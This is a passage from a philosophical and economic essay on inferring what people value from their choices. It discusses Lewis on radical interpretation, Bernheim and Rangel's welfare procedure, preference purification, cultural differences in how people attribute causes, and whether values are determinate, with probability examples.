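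An interpreter who sees nothing wrong with biscuits would score the greedy account six out of six and the sensible one only four. Lewis expected the complaint that this is just the interpreter's opinion, and answered, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" His reply is fair up to a point, since interpreters can only judge by their own opinions. But it means that charity will mislead an interpreter about people with unusual values unless other evidence outweighs it.

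Lewis accepts that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the principles, and that several compromises may then be equally good. His example is a compulsive thief with confused desires. But he refuses to accept that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved this possible, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo, and it is more an expression of confidence than an argument.

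In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. If one calculator has a defect that changes what the state does, we still say that the number is in the register, because that is what the state means in the model generally. In the same way, a state of Karl's brain could be a desire for fame because it plays that role in most people, even if it plays an unusual role in Karl.

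Comparison with other people helps somewhat with poker-playing Alice, whose brain contains a number that could be her estimate of winning or of losing. If the same part of the brain tracks the chance of winning in nearly everyone else, we can label it that way in Alice too, and she could then be someone who really does act against her own wishes. The method still requires an interpretation of people in general, so it could not tell us that everyone's beliefs and wishes were the reverse of what we suppose. Lewis would see no problem in this, since he holds that the interpretation that best fits the principles is correct by definition.

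### Discarding choices

Economists who advise governments use a more modest procedure. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) argue that choices are a good guide to a person's welfare because they are that person's choices, whether or not they reflect anything else. They do not try to find out what the person values underneath those choices.

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision by its options and its "ancillary conditions", features such as the order of the menu or the time of day that may affect the choice but should not affect the evaluation. They count x as unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person's choices conflict, the procedure leaves the two options unranked.

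This rule never ranks options in a circle. Maurice picks home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. If all three preferences were unambiguous, he could not choose anything from a menu of all three options, because each would lose to another. But he has to choose something. If he picks Rome, he has chosen it while home was available, so home is not unambiguously better. The same argument works for a circle of any length.

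Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding what counts as an ancillary condition by asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for you, so colour belongs to the option. But if a planner keeps Maurice at home, he has not turned down the mountains and nobody can call him a coward, so his reason for distinguishing two ways of staying at home disappears. This makes sense for a planner who has to choose on his behalf, which is the problem the test was designed for, but an observer who wants to know what Maurice values should not ignore his fear of looking like a coward. Bernheim and Rangel allow other analysts to draw the line between options and ancillary conditions elsewhere.

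Bernheim and Rangel use evidence other than choices to decide which choices to discard. Someone might choose x when they hear the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should go by the first choice. An eye test or a brain scan showing that the person could not read the description would justify the same decision. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that someone made while misunderstanding their options, and that contradicts choices they made without misunderstanding them. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right.

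We can apply this to a traveller who refuses the whole tour for $150 but buys the same three rides one at a time. The two decisions conflict, so neither the tour nor staying at home is unambiguously better. If the traveller thought the first $50 covered all three rides, we can discard the purchases and conclude that staying at home was better. If the traveller knew the running total at every step, we keep both decisions, and the procedure doesn't determine which option was better.

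Bernheim and Rangel argue, in a similar case, that asking the person which decision to count would just produce another choice. If the traveller makes that choice at home, with no taxi waiting, it will probably favour the decision made in the same circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only choices that are consistent with each other, but any single choice is consistent by itself, so someone must still decide how many choices to consider together.

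Bernheim and Rangel mention in a note that impairments that stop people from doing what they want to do may also be relevant. This would let an observer discard purchases made under an irresistible craving. But to recognise such an impairment, the observer has to know what the traveller wanted to do, and cannot learn this from choices alone.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have shown if they had reasoned perfectly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Attention, mood and habit belong to the shell, and the economist tries to discount their influence and recover the inner agent's preferences. But nobody has explained how this agent thinks or why its preferences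 would be consistent.

In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug, and could sell it back, put a median value of $7.12 on it. Those who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups faced the same possible results, so the difference looks like an error, but it is hard to say whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Suppose one student would answer both ways. The table shows how Bernheim and Rangel's rule would treat this student if we discarded neither answer.

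| Money offered | If choosing | If selling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Mug | Mug | The mug is better |
| $5 | Money | Mug | No verdict |
| $9 | Money | Money | The money is better |

The student may never have had a single true price, and an economist who insisted on one would need a reason to choose between $3.12 and $7.12.

Infante and colleagues test whether perfect reasoning would supply the missing preference by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but also unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be, but there may be no correct way to trade health against enjoyment on Joe's behalf. If there is not, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking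 whichever is more prominent.

If SuperReasoner settles on fruit arbitrarily, its choice is no evidence of what Joe values, even if a rational agent should pick a rule and stick to it to avoid being led in circles.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers who face complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume that these customers would rather pay less, because anyone can rank the prices without knowing the customers' tastes, whereas ranking cake and fruit for someone requires knowing what they like.

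They liken Bernheim and Rangel's procedure to the reconstruction of hidden preferences because it also removes choices that people made when their reasoning was impaired. Thoma defends the procedure in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021), though she agrees that the idea of hidden preferences is problematic. If they are supposed to be real states of mind, then everyone who answers as Allais expected is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with the person's present concerns. Someone who knew everything might have no wish to read, but this does not show that an ignorant person has no interest in books.

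Thoma proposes starting instead from people's desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. A preference between two snacks is then a judgement about which better serves those desires, and it can be wrong by the person's own standards. She draws on a distinction in Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) between judgements about ends and judgements about means. Since the desires may be too vague to rank every pair of snacks, she thinks it is right to leave some pairs unranked.

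Sugden concedes in a reply to his critics that this part of the procedure does not need an inner rational agent, but he still objects to how it discards choices. In an easy case, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers its contents, and would have picked the red one if she had looked. Sugden accepts that calling this a mistake may be unobjectionable.

Sugden is less happy with an experiment on compound interest. Participants valued investments that were described either by their final payment or by their rate of return. For example, $100 growing to $200 in ten years is equivalent to $100 earning about 7.2% a year for ten years. When participants who did not understand compound interest valued the two descriptions differently, the researchers trusted the answer about the final payment. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the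 other. Unless Norma's thinking really separates facts about the payments from her feelings about waiting, there may be no factual belief for an economist to correct.

This objection seems too strong for investments, because we could work out the final payment for Norma and see whether she changes her answer. If she does, and has no other reason to care about how the investment is described, she probably misjudged the payment. The objection is more serious for cake and fruit. Sugden suspects that people's desires about health and pleasure can depend on the situation as much as their choices do, since whatever we are thinking about seems more important than it is. Thoma's starting point would then shift along with the choices it was supposed to explain.

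### Why people's judgements agree

People often agree about what a third person wants, and that person often agrees with them. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred from this agreement that people share normative assumptions, but the inference does not explain why they share them.

According to Armstrong, two observers who watch Nora reach similar conclusions because people share much of the mental equipment they use to interpret each other. Nora uses much the same equipment on herself, with better access to her own thoughts. Armstrong adds that this equipment works well in ordinary situations but may fail in very strange ones.

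If observers rely on a shared theory of persons that may be mistaken, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, just as ten thermometers from one factory may all read two degrees too high. On Lewis's view, however, such shared error has a limit, because the theory defines what it is to want something. People who use it competently could not all be wrong about everything at once.

The theory differs slightly between cultures. The psychologist Joan Miller compared how people in the United States and Hindus in India explained another person's behaviour. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions* reports that a larger share of the Americans' explanations referred to personality or attitude rather than the situation. The difference was greater among adults than among children, which suggests that people learn at least part of it as they grow up.

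*Culture and Cause* found a similar contrast between American and Chinese students in how they saw the causes of social events, but not physical events, so the difference seems to lie in their theories of people. It also compared newspaper reports of the same crimes. English-language papers emphasised the criminal's character more, and Chinese-language papers emphasised the circumstances more. The psychologist Lillard warns that what researchers know about everyday ideas of the mind comes mainly from people of European and American background.

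None of these studies measured what observers thought the person valued, so they do not show how far cultures disagree about that. But differences in how observers explain behaviour could easily affect what values they attribute. If one observer explains Nora's help with the move by her kindness, and another by a friend's request, the first will expect her to help strangers too.

How much such differences matter depends on what the observers disagree about. Suppose two people agree that regret is eight times as likely from a confused traveller as from one who is not confused, but initially give "confused" probabilities of 50% and 20%. Their estimates converge as evidence comes in, to 89% and 67% after one sign of regret and to 98% and 94% after a second, independent one. If both had started at 50% but disagreed about which kind of traveller was eight times as likely to feel regret, the same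 two signs would have left one at 98% and the other at 2%. People can mostly settle their disagreements about each other because they rarely disagree about what a sign such as regret indicates.

### Testing the three claims

In the 2020 exchange on LessWrong, Abram Demski claimed that behaviour alone cannot separate complex values from incoherence, that humans are incoherent, and that their values are highly complex. These claims can all be true together. Suppose two travellers have the same policy. The first has a long and intricate list of values, which does not include taxi rides, and keeps getting distracted. The second loves round trips and is never distracted. Nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour, but the first has complex values and is bad at getting what they want.

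The example works only if something besides the policy makes the two travellers different. Someone who thinks values are only patterns of choice would have to say the travellers have the same values, and could not accept all three claims. Demski's position therefore depends on his remark that we judge values by more than behaviour.

The order of the steps also matters. Demski starts from a partial list of what people want, such as food and sex, and judges their behaviour against it. If we inferred the list from the same behaviour by assuming that people always choose what they value most, the behaviour would match it perfectly. The list therefore has to rest partly on what people say, how they feel and what we assume about human beings in general.

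However, the third claim weakens the evidence for the second. If people's values are highly complex, a partial list leaves most of them out, and any apparent lapse might serve a value that isn't on the list. Nora may take the biscuit because she values her colleague's company. The more complex we think her values are, the less confident we should be that this was a lapse.

Demski's examples of food and sex do not remove this difficulty, but the example of the energy customers nearly does. We can tell that these customers have made a mistake without knowing everything they care about, because the two contracts differ only in price and money is useful for almost anything else they might want. If a customer would be annoyed to learn about the cheaper tariff and switches at once, that is further evidence of a mistake. Cases like this support the claim that people fail to pursue their values sensibly,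 however many values they have.

Mistakes such as misreading a tariff do not show that a customer's values conflict, because someone with perfectly consistent preferences can make them too. Demski used "incoherent" to cover this kind of failure as well, but the fault is in the planner (how the person chooses), not in the reward function (what the person values). To show that someone's values conflict, we would need cases where they understand the options, have time to think, and still want incompatible things.

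### What there is to find out

Whether the observer's 89% is the probability of anything depends on what values are. Many people would say it is the probability of a hidden fact. The traveller either loves round trips or does not, and regret is evidence of which, as paralysis is evidence of polio. This view easily explains how everyone, including the traveller, could be wrong about what the traveller values. The difficulty is identifying the fact. Even if it is a pattern in the brain, something must make that pattern a love of round trips rather than a weakness for taxis.

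For Lewis, the best overall interpretation of people determines what the traveller values. The 89% is then an estimate of what that interpretation would attribute to the traveller if we had all the physical facts. Values are still real on this view, and an observer with limited evidence can get them wrong. But if Indian and American common sense contained different platitudes about persons, they might lead to different best interpretations, and Lewis would need a reason to prefer one.

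Others deny that there is always a single correct answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine through Davidson to Lewis and Dennett. Lewis allows that if several interpretations tie for best, what Karl wants is indeterminate wherever they conflict. We could then attribute to him only the desires that all the interpretations share or, more daringly, every desire that appears in any of them.

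An observer can include this possibility in the calculation by giving, say, a 40% chance to the confused traveller, 40% to the lover of round trips, and 20% to a traveller with no settled view, whose feelings follow whatever somebody has just mentioned. The traveller expresses regret when asked about the money, but none when asked later about the views. Suppose the unsettled traveller has a 0.9 chance of giving each of these answers. As before, the confused traveller has a 0.8 chance of expressing regret and the lover of round trips a 0.1 chance, whatever the question.

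| Account | Starting probability | Chance of both answers | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 24% |
| Loves round trips | 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 14% |
| No settled view | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 62% |

An observer who considered only the first two accounts would have put "confused" at 64% and missed the most likely explanation. Indeterminacy about one tour does not make all of the traveller's values indeterminate. The traveller may, for example, have no doubt about wanting their children to be safe.

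The most sceptical position is that people have no values, only actions, words and electrical activity in their brains, and that talk of values is a convenient way to summarise these. This is a natural conclusion to draw from the failure to find values in behaviour or on a brain scan, and it is a useful warning against expecting a complete list in a person's head. But a word can apply to something without matching any single physical part of it, as "flooping" did to the factory worker's machine. The sceptic also has to give up the idea of a mistake, because if the customer with the expensive electricity contract values nothing, they lost nothing they cared about by misreading the tariff.
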